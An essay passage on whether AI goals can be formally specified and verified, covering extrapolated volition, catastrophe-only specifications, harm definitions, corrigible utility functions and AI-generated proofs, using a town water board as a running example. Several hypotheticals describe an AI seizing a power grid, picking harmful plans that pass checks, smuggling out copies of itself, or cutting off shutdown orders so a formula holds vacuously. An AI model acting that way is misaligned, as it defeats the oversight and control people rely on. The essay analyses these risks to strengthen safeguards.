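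Yudkowsky doesn't count this agreement by majority vote. A strong and consistent wish of 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent, and it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He describes three difficulties with predicting a person's wishes, which he calls ad hoc:

- Spread: the prediction is uncertain, because the person might come to want any of several things.
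- Muddle: the person would complain whichever option they got.
- Distance: the predicted wish is hard to explain to the person as they are now.

If spread and muddle are too great, the system should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

He calls the extrapolation method itself "something complicated" and warns that giving a method the right name doesn't make it work. Later writers tried to supply the missing mathematics. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good the author would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The definition has the form of an equation, but its right-hand side is still in English.

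*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) goes further by proposing a goal for an AI, which is roughly to maximise a score that a mathematical model of a particular person would settle on if she had an enormous amount of time and computing power to think about it. Christiano believed this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. One worry is that the imagined person may try to predict what the AI will do, which could give the AI a way to influence its own goal.

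June Ku's MetaEthical.AI starts from a brain instead of a conversation or a vote. *New Metaethical AI Summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* describes a brain's "rational utility function" as the one it would reach by making better decisions about what to value, without unrelated distortions. A reader asked how to measure which distortions are unrelated. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on Metaethical AI with Questions from Stuart*, a commenter preferred Christiano's design because it assumes less about the nature of ethics. The commenter also doubted that a person's basic norms determine their moral views, since those views seem to depend heavily on competition for status.

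Tamsin Leake's QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval") uses a real event in which a person receives a question on a computer and later saves an answer. A formula locates the question in a mathematical model of the physical world, replaces it with a different question, and determines what the person would have answered. Chaining many such steps could give the person a very long time to work out a goal.

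| Proposal | What is formal | What it assumes | What anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Nothing yet | People's wishes would largely agree after reflection | Short extrapolations, by giving people the facts and asking them |
| Christiano's formalization | A definition of the score | The model matches the person, and her judgement survives a very long period of thought | Very little, because nobody can run the process |
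| MetaEthical.AI | A program that derives goals from brains | Unlimited computing power, a complete causal model of the brains, and a disputed theory of value | The program's logic on tiny invented brains |
| QACI | An expression for what the person would have answered | The formula finds the right question, and the person reflects well | Whether it finds the right data in a toy world |

QACI is especially exposed to the reference problem, because the formula has to pick out one computer file from a description of physics.

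A goal can therefore be perfectly precise and still be useless to a verifier. A verifier might not need to run Christiano's process, since mathematicians can prove facts about numbers too large to write down. But it would have to prove something useful, such as that the reflecting person would never give a high score to poisoning the town. We are confident that the person wouldn't because we know what people are like, but nobody has derived it from a model of a brain.

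By contrast, nobody has a formula for what Fred wants, but we can open both boxes and ask him. This works for short extrapolations, where he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. It works less well when he would need years of education first, and it fails when his present self could never understand the conclusion. Proposals that extrapolate further are therefore harder to test on real people.

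### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed description of human values can keep a highly capable, autonomous system aligned. Spizzirri's argument combines three old philosophical problems:

1. Facts about what people choose don't establish what anyone ought to choose.
2. Human values are plural, and some have no common measure.
3. A capable system changes the world, so the concepts in its specification stop fitting.

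Researchers have partial remedies for each of these problems, but Spizzirri claims that the remedies undermine one another. Collecting more behavioural data is meant to help with the gap between facts and norms, but the data reflect conflicting values. Keeping several objectives is meant to respect plural values, but the meaning of those objectives changes as the system operates.

The gap between facts and norms matters more for "benefit humanity" than for "do what the overseers intend", because what the overseers intend is itself a fact about them, however hard it is to discover. For "benefit humanity", somebody has to adopt a norm, such as that health comes before cost. The board can do this openly and take responsibility for it, without deriving the norm from data. A proof then holds relative to that norm, just as it holds relative to a world model. Spizzirri objects to a similar suggestion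 on the grounds that assuming a norm only relocates the gap. That's true, but it doesn't undermine a guarantee that states its assumptions.

If some values have no common measure, a single utility function can't represent them all, but a specification can still include several separate requirements. Spizzirri accepts that a system can represent several objectives, but points out that it must still pick one plan, which takes a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. An arbitrary choice seems harmless if every remaining plan is acceptable, but the board has already made trade-offs in deciding what is acceptable, since a stricter limit on lead means higher bills.

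Spizzirri supports the third claim with the example of consent. Designers who first require a system to get consent may simply mean that the user says yes. If users later grow attached to the system and say yes because they trust it, they can approve explicitly without choosing freely, and the specification doesn't distinguish between the two. The example is convincing, but it doesn't show that every concept will change. A limit on lead in micrograms per litre will mean the same thing in fifty years, even if doctors come to think it too high. Spizzirri agrees that fixed specifications are often good enough for systems with narrow tasks and outside monitoring.

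Spizzirri argues that the problem begins at "closure", the point at which a specification stops responding to the process it governs. Regular updates are not enough, because each one replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". Spizzirri wants a system that can revise both its goals and the concepts behind them through continuous contact with people's moral debates.

A verifier would have nothing definite to check such a system against. The designers could fix the rules for revision and verify those, but Spizzirri considers a fixed procedure just another closed specification. If a concept takes years to drift, a yearly review may keep the mismatch small. Spizzirri concedes that frequent updates can keep it tolerable, but expects them to fail when a system exploits mismatches faster than people can review them. That is a strong reason to keep authorisations short. Whether it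 is also a reason to give up fixed targets altogether depends on how fast the mismatch grows, which the argument doesn't establish.

Spizzirri also acknowledges that other remedies might work even if the known ones fail, and that "open specification" may be only a placeholder for a solution. Nobody yet knows whether people could monitor an open system without fixing a standard for it, and fixing one would close the system again.

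### When AI changes the values people judge it by

An open specification also gives the system more chances to influence its own goal. Independent engineers can write a board's reports to limit this influence, but if a whole society uses AI every day, AI may have affected every group's values. Maier and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that gradually changes its users' behaviour, and expect such effects to grow as systems become more powerful.

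Suppose that people come to value fairness after living with water rationing for ten years, but would come to value freedom if they lived with a free market in water instead. If "benefit" means that people approve of the result according to the values they hold at that point, both policies count as beneficial, and the system can choose whichever is easier. Using today's values instead isn't safe either, for the same reason as in the example of the board and the crack in the dam.

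Collecting new data doesn't settle which values to use, and it can amplify the system's influence. Großmann describes research on predictive policing, in which software sends more officers to an area, they observe more crime there, and the new records lead the software to send even more. This can happen even if every record is accurate. Similarly, if a system promotes rationing, surveys may accurately show growing support for rationing, and updating the system based on those surveys will make it promote rationing further.

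Coherent extrapolated volition was partly an attempt to predict what people would want after they had changed, before they actually changed. But people could change in many ways, and the designers would still have to specify which influences count as learning and which as manipulation.

### Whether a fair process is easier to specify

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) accept that people's values differ and propose that AI systems follow principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but thinks it moves the problem to defining a fair process. Spizzirri makes a similar objection to theories that define right and wrong by a rational procedure, because philosophers disagree about which procedure to use. Choosing one by vote would require a procedure for the vote, which would also have to be chosen, and so on.

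Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences only partly represent human values. They propose aligning each system with the norms of its social role instead, and letting the people it affects help decide those norms. The manager of a water supply, for example, must publish test results, warn people before cutting off their water and treat similar households alike. Many such duties are already in laws and licences, and several are simple enough to write in temporal logic. But these duties offer little guidance for new roles, such as a general assistant to millions of people, and some existing norms are unjust.

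Parts of a fair process are much easier to specify than benefit itself. "Every adult resident may cast one vote, and the plan with the most votes takes effect" refers to a register, a count and an action, all of which a world model can represent. Observers who disagree about the plan can still check whether the rule was followed, and people who will never agree on the value of salmon often accept the result of the same election. Ge and colleagues also use exact conditions, and they proved that their own rule satisfies them.

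Defining "fair" still involves some of the original choices. Somebody has to decide whether the villagers downstream can vote, which plans appear on the ballot and how to count the votes. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of counting rankings will meet all the usual demands. Children and future generations can't take part, so someone has to represent them. The voters also need accurate information and freedom from pressure, which are as difficult to define as real agreement to a new tariff. The vote produces a principle in ordinary language, which designers must still translate into a specification.

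A town can manage these difficulties because it already has an electoral roll, courts and a habit of accepting the result. Humanity has no comparable institution with authority over everyone. Choosing one positive vision of the future for all people would require far more agreement than only ruling some futures out, which is why Yudkowsky wanted extrapolated wishes against an outcome to count for more than wishes in favor of one.

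## Specifying only the absence of catastrophe

People who disagree about what the river's salmon are worth can still agree that nobody should poison the reservoir. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wants to build on this kind of agreement. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposes that designers specify the absence of a catastrophe instead of trying to specify value. They might also specify a handful of bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water.

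The AI systems that produce the plans could still be extremely capable, but people would keep them contained and carry out only plans that pass a formal check. Dalrymple hopes this would give people time to work out what humanity would want on reflection, which is a harder problem. He accepts that the absence of a catastrophe is also hard to specify, because it requires connecting human concepts with the physical causes that an AI system can affect. AI systems of about human ability would do much of the scientific modelling. People would check the concepts and the specification rather than the plans, since requirements are usually far simpler than blueprints.

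### Why the score needs a ceiling

Suppose the task is to keep every home in the town supplied for thirty days. Running the pumps sensibly succeeds with probability 0.985. If the system also takes control of the regional power grid, so that nobody can cut off its electricity, the probability rises to 0.999. A system that maximises the probability of success will take the grid, even though the task sounds modest. Dalrymple's remedy is to cap the score, for example at 98 per cent:

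score = min(probability of success, 0.98).

Both plans now score 0.98, so the system gains nothing by taking the grid. Cross and colleagues' theorems are also favourable to goals like this, which many outcomes satisfy completely.

However, if the plans tie, the system has no more reason to choose the modest one. Dalrymple therefore adds a penalty for diverging from the course the world would have taken if no powerful AI system had acted. He scores whole histories, including the system's actions, so that a plan can't score well just by ending well. He also wants a timer that shuts the system down, so that seizing power helps it only if the benefits come quickly.

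The penalty could itself encourage meddling. If the world model predicts that the mayor will lose the next election, the system could reduce its penalty by making sure that she does. Dalrymple's answer is for the model to treat human behaviour largely as a range of possibilities with no probabilities attached. The system then has no single predicted course to enforce, and he expects that leaving people alone will be the best way to limit the worst-case divergence. One reader asked how anyone would define "divergence" so that this follows, given that everything a useful system does has knock-on effects on people. Dalrymple's list doesn't define the term, although the whole proposal depends heavily on it.

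A cap of 98 per cent may suit the water supply but would be far too low for avoiding catastrophe, because a 2 per cent risk in each thirty-day period adds up to more than one chance in five over a year. The board needs a separate, much stricter limit for catastrophes.

An absolute limit may be impossible to meet, because dams crack and rivers flood even without AI. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a research programme's thesis from May 2026, gives the example of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would be if the system did nothing. If the town already has a 10 in 10,000 chance of contamination, the board might allow 11 in 10,000. But once the system runs the pumps, "doing nothing" means the pumps stop, and almost any plan looks safe compared with that. The board would have to choose another baseline, such as what its engineers would have done.

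### A plan that passes

For the next thirty days, or 720 hours, the board's specification might be

P≥0.98 [G≤720 supplied] ∧ P≤0.0001 [F≤720 catastrophe],

where "catastrophe" is true if any of these things happens:

- the water at any tap exceeds a legal limit for a poison;
- the dam fails;
- more than a hundred homes go without water for a whole day;
- the engineers lose manual control.

Now suppose the system lowers the pressure in the mains every night to save electricity. Household taps still run, so every home counts as supplied. But the fire hydrants need more pressure and stop working at night, so a street burns down one night even though the plan satisfies the specification.

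The board can add hydrants to the list, but other harmful plans will still pass. A cheaper treatment might make the water slightly more acidic, slowly corroding the old pipes until the lead at the tap exceeds the limit in the eighth month. Every earlier check would pass, and by the time one failed, the pipes would be ruined. The time limit that reduces the incentive to seize power also makes slow harms easier to miss.

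Because the specification has a ceiling, the system gains nothing by looking for such plans. If it picks at random from the plans that pass, and 1 in 100 of them disables the hydrants, the risk is 1 per cent a month, or about 11 per cent a year. But if the board asks for the cheapest plan that passes, that plan may well disable the hydrants every time.

The penalty for divergence could protect the hydrants even if nobody listed them, as long as the world model includes them. This resembles the safe option in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged. But any measure of divergence has to weigh a loss of hydrant pressure against every other change in the town, and choosing those weights means deciding what matters.

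Damage to people's minds is even harder to list. A commenter on Dalrymple's proposal gave the example of AI persuasion so effective that it drives everyone practically insane. To rule this out, a specification would have to distinguish good arguments from manipulative ones, which may require a full account of human values. Dalrymple replied that the contained system would never argue with people about what is right. It would offer only a controller and a proof that it meets the specification, and people would settle the moral questions beforehand, with help from AI systems no smarter than they are. He also expects the penalty to steer the search away from controllers that spread propaganda. He conceded that someone could misuse the method by building a detailed model of how people respond to language.

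### Defining harm

The board could try to replace its list with a single requirement that the system harm nobody. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a formal definition of harm in 2022. It uses a causal model, which describes how events depend on one another, together with a person's utility for each outcome and a default utility d, roughly what she could normally expect. An action a harms her if

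1. the actual outcome o is worse for her than the default, so u(o) < d; and
2. for some alternative action a′ and some better outcome o′, doing a rather than a′ caused o rather than o′.

The causal definition handles counterexamples to the simpler idea that harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose a contractor pours solvent into a water main at noon. A second contractor arrives at one o'clock to do the same, sees that it's already been done, and leaves. The residents fall ill, but they would have fallen ill without the first contractor too, so by the simpler idea he didn't harm them. The causal definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the second contractor poured nothing. Given that, the residents would have stayed healthy if the first contractor hadn't acted, so he caused the illness and harmed them.

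The default separates harming people from failing to help them. If the system could take £10 off everyone's bill but doesn't, the residents are no worse off than they could expect, so the system hasn't harmed them.

Rationing is harder, because whether the system harms anyone depends on which default the board picks. Suppose residents normally use 140 litres of water a day. In a drought, the system limits them to 80 litres and saves the rest for the hospital, although it could have given them 110. This harms every resident if the default is 140 litres, but nobody if the default is an emergency minimum of 50. With a default of 140 litres, no plan can satisfy "never harm anyone" during a drought, since every way of sharing the water leaves somebody short who could have had more. With a default of 50, the system may keep the town on 51 litres forever. A default based on what people have come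 to expect is no safer, because the system could lower it by cutting the supply slowly.

### Whether a definition of harm can be complete

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that harm cannot be completely specified, however it is defined. Let O be the truth about whether a situation is harmful. Its entropy, H(O), measures how uncertain we are about O before we consult the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) between O and the specification I measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that I(O; I) < H(O) whenever harm is "external" to the specification, so some uncertainty remains.

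The result depends on what "external" means. In the proof sketch, it means that O contains information that is not in the specification. This assumes the conclusion, since a specification that lacks some of the information in O can't determine O. If "external" meant only that harm exists outside the specification, the theorem would be false. A coin is external to a notebook, for example, but the notebook can still contain a complete record of how the coin landed.

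Young's better reason to expect a gap is that people mean different things by "harm". If half of them count emotional distress and half don't, the word has one bit of what Young calls semantic entropy, and no specification will match everybody's usage. Young conjectures that any such ambiguity rules out guaranteed alignment. In support, Young argues that because there is some uncertainty about harm, the specification can't remove all of it, but this doesn't follow.

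A specification doesn't need to be complete to prevent every catastrophe, because it can reject some harmless plans along with all the harmful ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible plans are harmful. A cautious specification rejects 200 plans, including all 10. A looser one rejects 9 of the harmful plans and nothing else. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values being better. The cautious specification scores about 0.29 and the looser one about 0.86, yet only the looser one lets a harmful plan through. The cautious specification also rejects 190 harmless plans, which may be acceptable if enough useful ones remain.

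### Limits set by physics

The physicist Max Tegmark wants harms to be impossible under the laws of physics, which no AI system can break, however clever it is. He developed this idea in a 2023 paper with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and describes it in the talk *Provably Safe AI*.

The board could use such a limit against overdosing. Suppose the water flows through a tank of 10 million litres that already contains 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, and the limit is 4. If the board never keeps more than 30 kilograms of chlorine on site, adding all of it to the tank raises the concentration by at most 3 milligrams per litre. The limit holds whatever the software does, because the software can't create chlorine. But this proof assumes the tank is full and the chlorine mixes evenly. If it doesn't mix evenly, one street may get a much stronger dose. The limit also doesn't address lead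 or fire hydrants.

Tegmark is optimistic mainly because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could trust a proof from an AI system they don't understand. He says a proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of code. In a small demonstration, he and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted a program from it, and proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly. The specification for this program was easy to write because everybody agrees on what addition is.

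### Deference as the specification

Designers could also specify that the system must let people correct it or switch it off, a property called corrigibility. In the off-switch game, a system defers only if its beliefs about its overseer make that worthwhile. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds deference into the goal directly, with five separate utility functions in order of priority:

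1. deferring to people;
2. preserving their access to the off switch;
3. telling the truth;
4. having little impact on the world;
5. doing the task, for a bounded reward.

Nayebi combines these in a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that no gain lower on the list can make up for a loss higher up. A large weight can guarantee this only if failures have a minimum size. If the task reward lies between 0 and 1, and any failure to defer lowers the deference score by at least 0.1, a weight of more than 10 on deference is enough. If the task reward were unbounded, no weight would be enough.

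Nayebi proves that such a system is exactly corrigible in a single round of an off-switch game in which neither side has to see everything. Another theorem covers systems that act over many steps and create copies of themselves. It shows that if developers learn each utility function from data with a mean-squared error of ε, and the system's planning is within ε of optimal, the probability of violating any of the safety properties is bounded and people still benefit overall.

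A mean-squared error is an average, so it matters which situations the average covers. A learned function that is wrong by 1 in one situation out of 10,000 has a mean-squared error of only 0.0001, and that situation might be the one in which somebody reaches for the switch. Truthfulness and low impact also need to be defined, which is about as hard as defining divergence.

Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can modify the system arbitrarily, no algorithm can always decide whether the modified system will ever violate corrigibility, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). Over a fixed, finite period the question is decidable and a verifier can certify safety efficiently, which is another argument for short authorisations.

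The specification for a deferential system doesn't need to define what is good for the town, so it is much shorter. But the system will obey if the board orders it to cut off a district because of how residents voted.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, responds to Tegmark and Omohundro's paper and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that formal methods won't give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. For example, engineers used a formal tool to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars had no internal faults of certain kinds, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions, so a perfect proof about the code would not reduce the other 80 per cent. Hatfield-Dodds (2024),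 in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly likes formal verification but thinks many papers overstate what it can do.

Dickson's main example is machines that synthesise DNA. A proof that such a machine will never make anything harmful needs a definition of "harmful" and a way to predict what a new virus would do to a human body. He thinks only a full simulation of the body could make that prediction. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

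Omohundro replied that the specification doesn't need to include "harmful". A biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe and sign them cryptographically, and the machine would make only signed sequences. Another commenter called Dickson's simulation argument a straw man for this reason. Omohundro's rule is much easier to specify, but Dickson was also responding to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposed bounding the risk of harmful applications. His objection holds against that broader aim. Omohundro's rule is only as good as the board's judgement, though the same is true of safety in laboratories today.

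Misinformation is harder to handle in this way. Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so it isn't clear what a specification should forbid. Tegmark and Omohundro instead propose keeping persuasive bots out of the media by requiring proof that a human is posting. That requirement is more precise, but a human can still post the misleading photograph.

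Another participant explained why side effects are so difficult to specify. A programmer can prove that her software will never run two motors in opposite directions, but she can't prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database without first describing every way the rest of the world can break. Omohundro's approach instead specifies the things at risk, so that the database provably withstands anything an attacker sends it. This replaces one impossible specification with many feasible ones. But the approach protects only what people have thought to harden, and a third participant pointed out that a hostile AI system could build its own facilities somewhere out of reach.

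Omohundro also pointed to the success of bridges. Engineers have good design rules, and software could prove that a new bridge follows all of them. A critic answered that these rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that somebody who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still design one that did. Omohundro agreed that today's rules probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, but said a proof would at least let everyone confirm that a designer had followed them. The critic's point seems to me the most damaging in the exchange, because an untrusted AI system might search for such a design.

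Finally, Omohundro appealed to Gödel's completeness theorem, which he took to mean that any safety property a system has can be formally proved. The theorem applies to statements that follow from a given set of axioms, so it doesn't apply to a property that nobody has stated, or to one that is true of the real system but doesn't follow from the chosen axioms.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

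The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple started at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) sets out the programme's underlying belief that people will eventually be able to build auditable models of everything physical and social that human flourishing depends on. A catastrophe specification for the whole world would need something like these models.

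ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI systems, with numerical guarantees of the kind people expect for nuclear power and passenger aircraft. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, a secure facility would contain the most advanced AI and use it to produce narrower applications, each with a mathematical guarantee of safety in its context of use. ARIA intended to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the machine learning for this.

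ARIA cancelled that part. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI systems had improved faster than expected, so it made more sense to build better tools for them than to train specialised systems. The second thesis, by the new programme director Nora Ammann, moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking formal models, specifications and proofs. Ammann also says the programme changed course because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that in September 2026 it opened a call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then attack the software.

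Neither reason is that catastrophe proved impossible to specify, but the programme is no longer trying to show that it can be specified. "No attacker can read this memory without the key" is much easier to state than "no catastrophe occurs", and success with the first will tell us little about the second. Ammann still lists water and wastewater operations as possible applications. She also acknowledges in her thesis that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust will rest more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine most carefully.

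### How much fragility remains

A list of catastrophes can be much shorter than a list of everything people value, and an omission from it is less dangerous, because the system gains nothing by causing a catastrophe that was left out. But how dangerous an omission is depends on who chooses the plan. If one in a million plans that pass the check leads to an unlisted catastrophe, choosing a plan at random carries a one-in-a-million risk. A hostile system that understands the list could pick such a plan every time. The hostile case is the one that matters, because the guarantee is meant to let people use plans from systems they don't trust. Dalrymple would limit the complexity of plans, partly so that a system can't use one to smuggle out a copy of itself. Simpler plans also leave fewer places to hide a harmful choice, but a harmful plan can itself be very simple, such as lowering the pressure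 in the mains every night.

Several people can combine their lists of catastrophes without weighing one person's gains against another's, which avoids some of the trouble with adding up utilities. However, it may be impossible to avoid everything on the combined list. For example, one resident may consider fluoride in the water mass poisoning, while another thinks that removing it would ruin residents' teeth.

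For such conflicts, Dalrymple suggests a form of bargaining in which the fallback is to let a randomly chosen person decide everything. A commenter objected that this gives fanatics enormous power. Suppose one resident in a thousand would have the AI system torture all the others, and each of the others values being tortured at minus a million. The risk of torture then lowers the fallback's value to each of them by about 1,000, so they might accept almost any outcome better than the fallback. Ruling out torture in advance would remove the threat, but the residents would then need to agree on what to rule out before bargaining.

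## Checking the specification itself

Once the water board has a list of catastrophes, someone has to prove that a plan avoids them. Until recently, this step took the most work. Two of the best-known verified programs, the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler, each took experts many person-years. AI systems have since made proofs far easier to produce, but a proof doesn't help the town if it proves the wrong property.

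### Proofs by the million lines

Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives a small example of the fall in human work needed for formal proofs. The company's engineers proved, for a model of their blockchain software, that every transaction it accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and the company now thinks AI agents could do more than 95 per cent of the work.

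The change has been larger in mathematics. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that an Anthropic model took 11 days to write out a proof of the theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic had expected this to take several years.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called a kernel checks each step against basic axioms. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's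 Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library ran several such checkers and certified a day later that "both the statement and the proof" were correct.

A kernel can verify that 17 million lines prove a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. This was manageable because the hypothesis takes only a few lines of Lean to state, and mathematicians have long agreed on what it means. As the reporter Cade Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, software seldom comes with such a statement, so someone has to write one first.

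### A property that came with the code

In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and the company Theorem chose a property that programmers had already partly specified in fuzz tests. Many open-source libraries have these tests, which run the code on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and look for crashes. Claude turned the tests into formal specifications and proved that the compiled code of 123 libraries satisfies them.

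The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test hands data to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property proved is that on any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmers wrote into the code). No test could try all those inputs, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

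OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. A separate tool, Rocq, checked the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. One, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian report.

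The proofs apply to programs that run as a single thread, contain all their library code in one file, and run in a model of a RISC-V processor with Linux. They don't cover faulty hardware, so an attack like rowhammer could still succeed. The property is also narrow, because a decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would never crash and so would satisfy it.

The researchers could use "does not crash" as a specification without asking what 123 groups of developers were trying to achieve, because nearly every programmer wants it. A crash is also an event inside the computer, so a model of the processor already includes it. Whether a program "benefits the user" depends on what the user is trying to do and what happens to her afterwards, and no model of a processor includes either.

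The researchers went beyond crashes in two cases, and in both they had something to compare the code with. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows RFC 1950, the published description of the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of CPython, the standard interpreter. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters, and the results matched 99.95 per cent of the time. OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases.

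Engineers have no standard interpreter for "benefits the user" that they could run alongside a new system to look for mismatches. *No Trust without regulation!* (2023) makes a related distinction between learned systems that have a formal specification, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, and those that have none. It places the first kind mostly in automatic control, where designers can state the right manoeuvre using positions and speeds.

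### Where verified software still goes wrong

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, which came from false assumptions behind the proofs, mostly about the interface between verified and unverified code. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had verified.

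The blog post *who watches the watchers* describes a similar experiment with a version of zlib that its programmers had verified in Lean. Fuzzing found no memory errors in the verified code but did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified software that executes Lean programs.

Even a careful verification leaves people with a long list of things to trust. The Ethereum Foundation's list for a virtual machine (software that imitates a processor) includes the official description of the processor, the tools that translate the code and the description into Lean, and the theorem statements and any axioms they rely on.

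FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, produces a proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Although this property is very clear, Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers don't promise that FlashProve's paper, Lean protocol and running code all agree. Someone therefore has to review the Lean statements by hand.

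*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends that reviewers of a formal proof check whether the verified model matches the real system, whether they can trace the assumptions, and whether the proof covers the critical properties. The water board's engineers could check the model by comparing its predictions with the measured flow in a pipe, but they have no similar measurement for coverage. If nobody listed the water supply to fire hydrants as a critical property, every measurement could match the model and the hydrants could still run dry during a fire.

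Because of these failures, we should be clear about what a proof covers, but they are hardly a reason to do without one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It says verification can't eliminate all risks but can secure substantial portions of vulnerable components.

### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

A specification can also pass because the situation it covers never comes up. Suppose the board requires the system to shut the dosing valve within an hour of a chlorine alarm:

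G(alarm → X shut).

The alarm should sound above 4 milligrams per litre, but somebody typed 40. The level never exceeds 10 in the world model, so the alarm never sounds there. An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so the verifier accepts the formula whatever the system does with the valve. Engineers say that such a formula passes vacuously.

Engineers can detect a vacuous pass of G(alarm → X shut) by also checking the opposite requirement, G(alarm → X ¬shut). If both formulas pass, the alarm never sounds, because a valve can't be both shut and not shut. Engineers at IBM reported in the 1990s that about 20 per cent of formulas passed vacuously when they first ran the verifier on a new hardware design. In their experience, each vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of its surroundings.

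A capable AI system might itself cause a formula to hold vacuously. For example, a system satisfies G(shutdown ordered → X off) if it switches off when the engineers order a shutdown, but also if it prevents any order from reaching it. The vacuity check would show that no order arrives in any history, but not whether this is because nothing ever goes wrong or because the system has disconnected the telephone the engineers use to order shutdowns. Someone who knows what the telephone is for has to examine the histories to find out.

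### What to compare a specification with

A checker can find a vacuous pass without knowing what the board wants, but needs that knowledge to find most other specification errors. AI systems can already help with easy cases. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, tested Claude Code on a set of programming problems and judged its specifications "arguably valid" for 98.8 per cent of them. The intended goal in such problems is usually narrow enough for a reader to compare with the formula.

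Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) is more cautious. Its AI agents sometimes proved specifications that nobody would want, but produced good ones after several rounds of criticism and revision. The paper calls auditing specifications and matching them to people's intent perhaps the most important open problem. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) likewise argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications, models and assumptions become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the hydrant example also supports it.

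One way to validate a specification is to have the verifier generate plans that satisfy it and look for ones that people would hate. If it generates a plan that lowers the pressure in the water mains every night, a fire chief will object at once, but an accountant might notice only the smaller electricity bill. The method depends on showing the bad plan to someone who would recognize the problem, with a description that includes the pressure at the hydrants.

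Engineers can also test a specification by deliberately adding faults to the model, such as a stuck valve, two sensors with swapped readings or dry hydrants, and checking whether the verifier now rejects the plan. If it rejects the plan for 37 of 40 faults, the other three may show what the specification leaves out. But engineers can only add faults that they recognise as faults. To test a specification of "benefit humanity" this way, they would need a collection of bad futures, and people disagree about which futures are bad.

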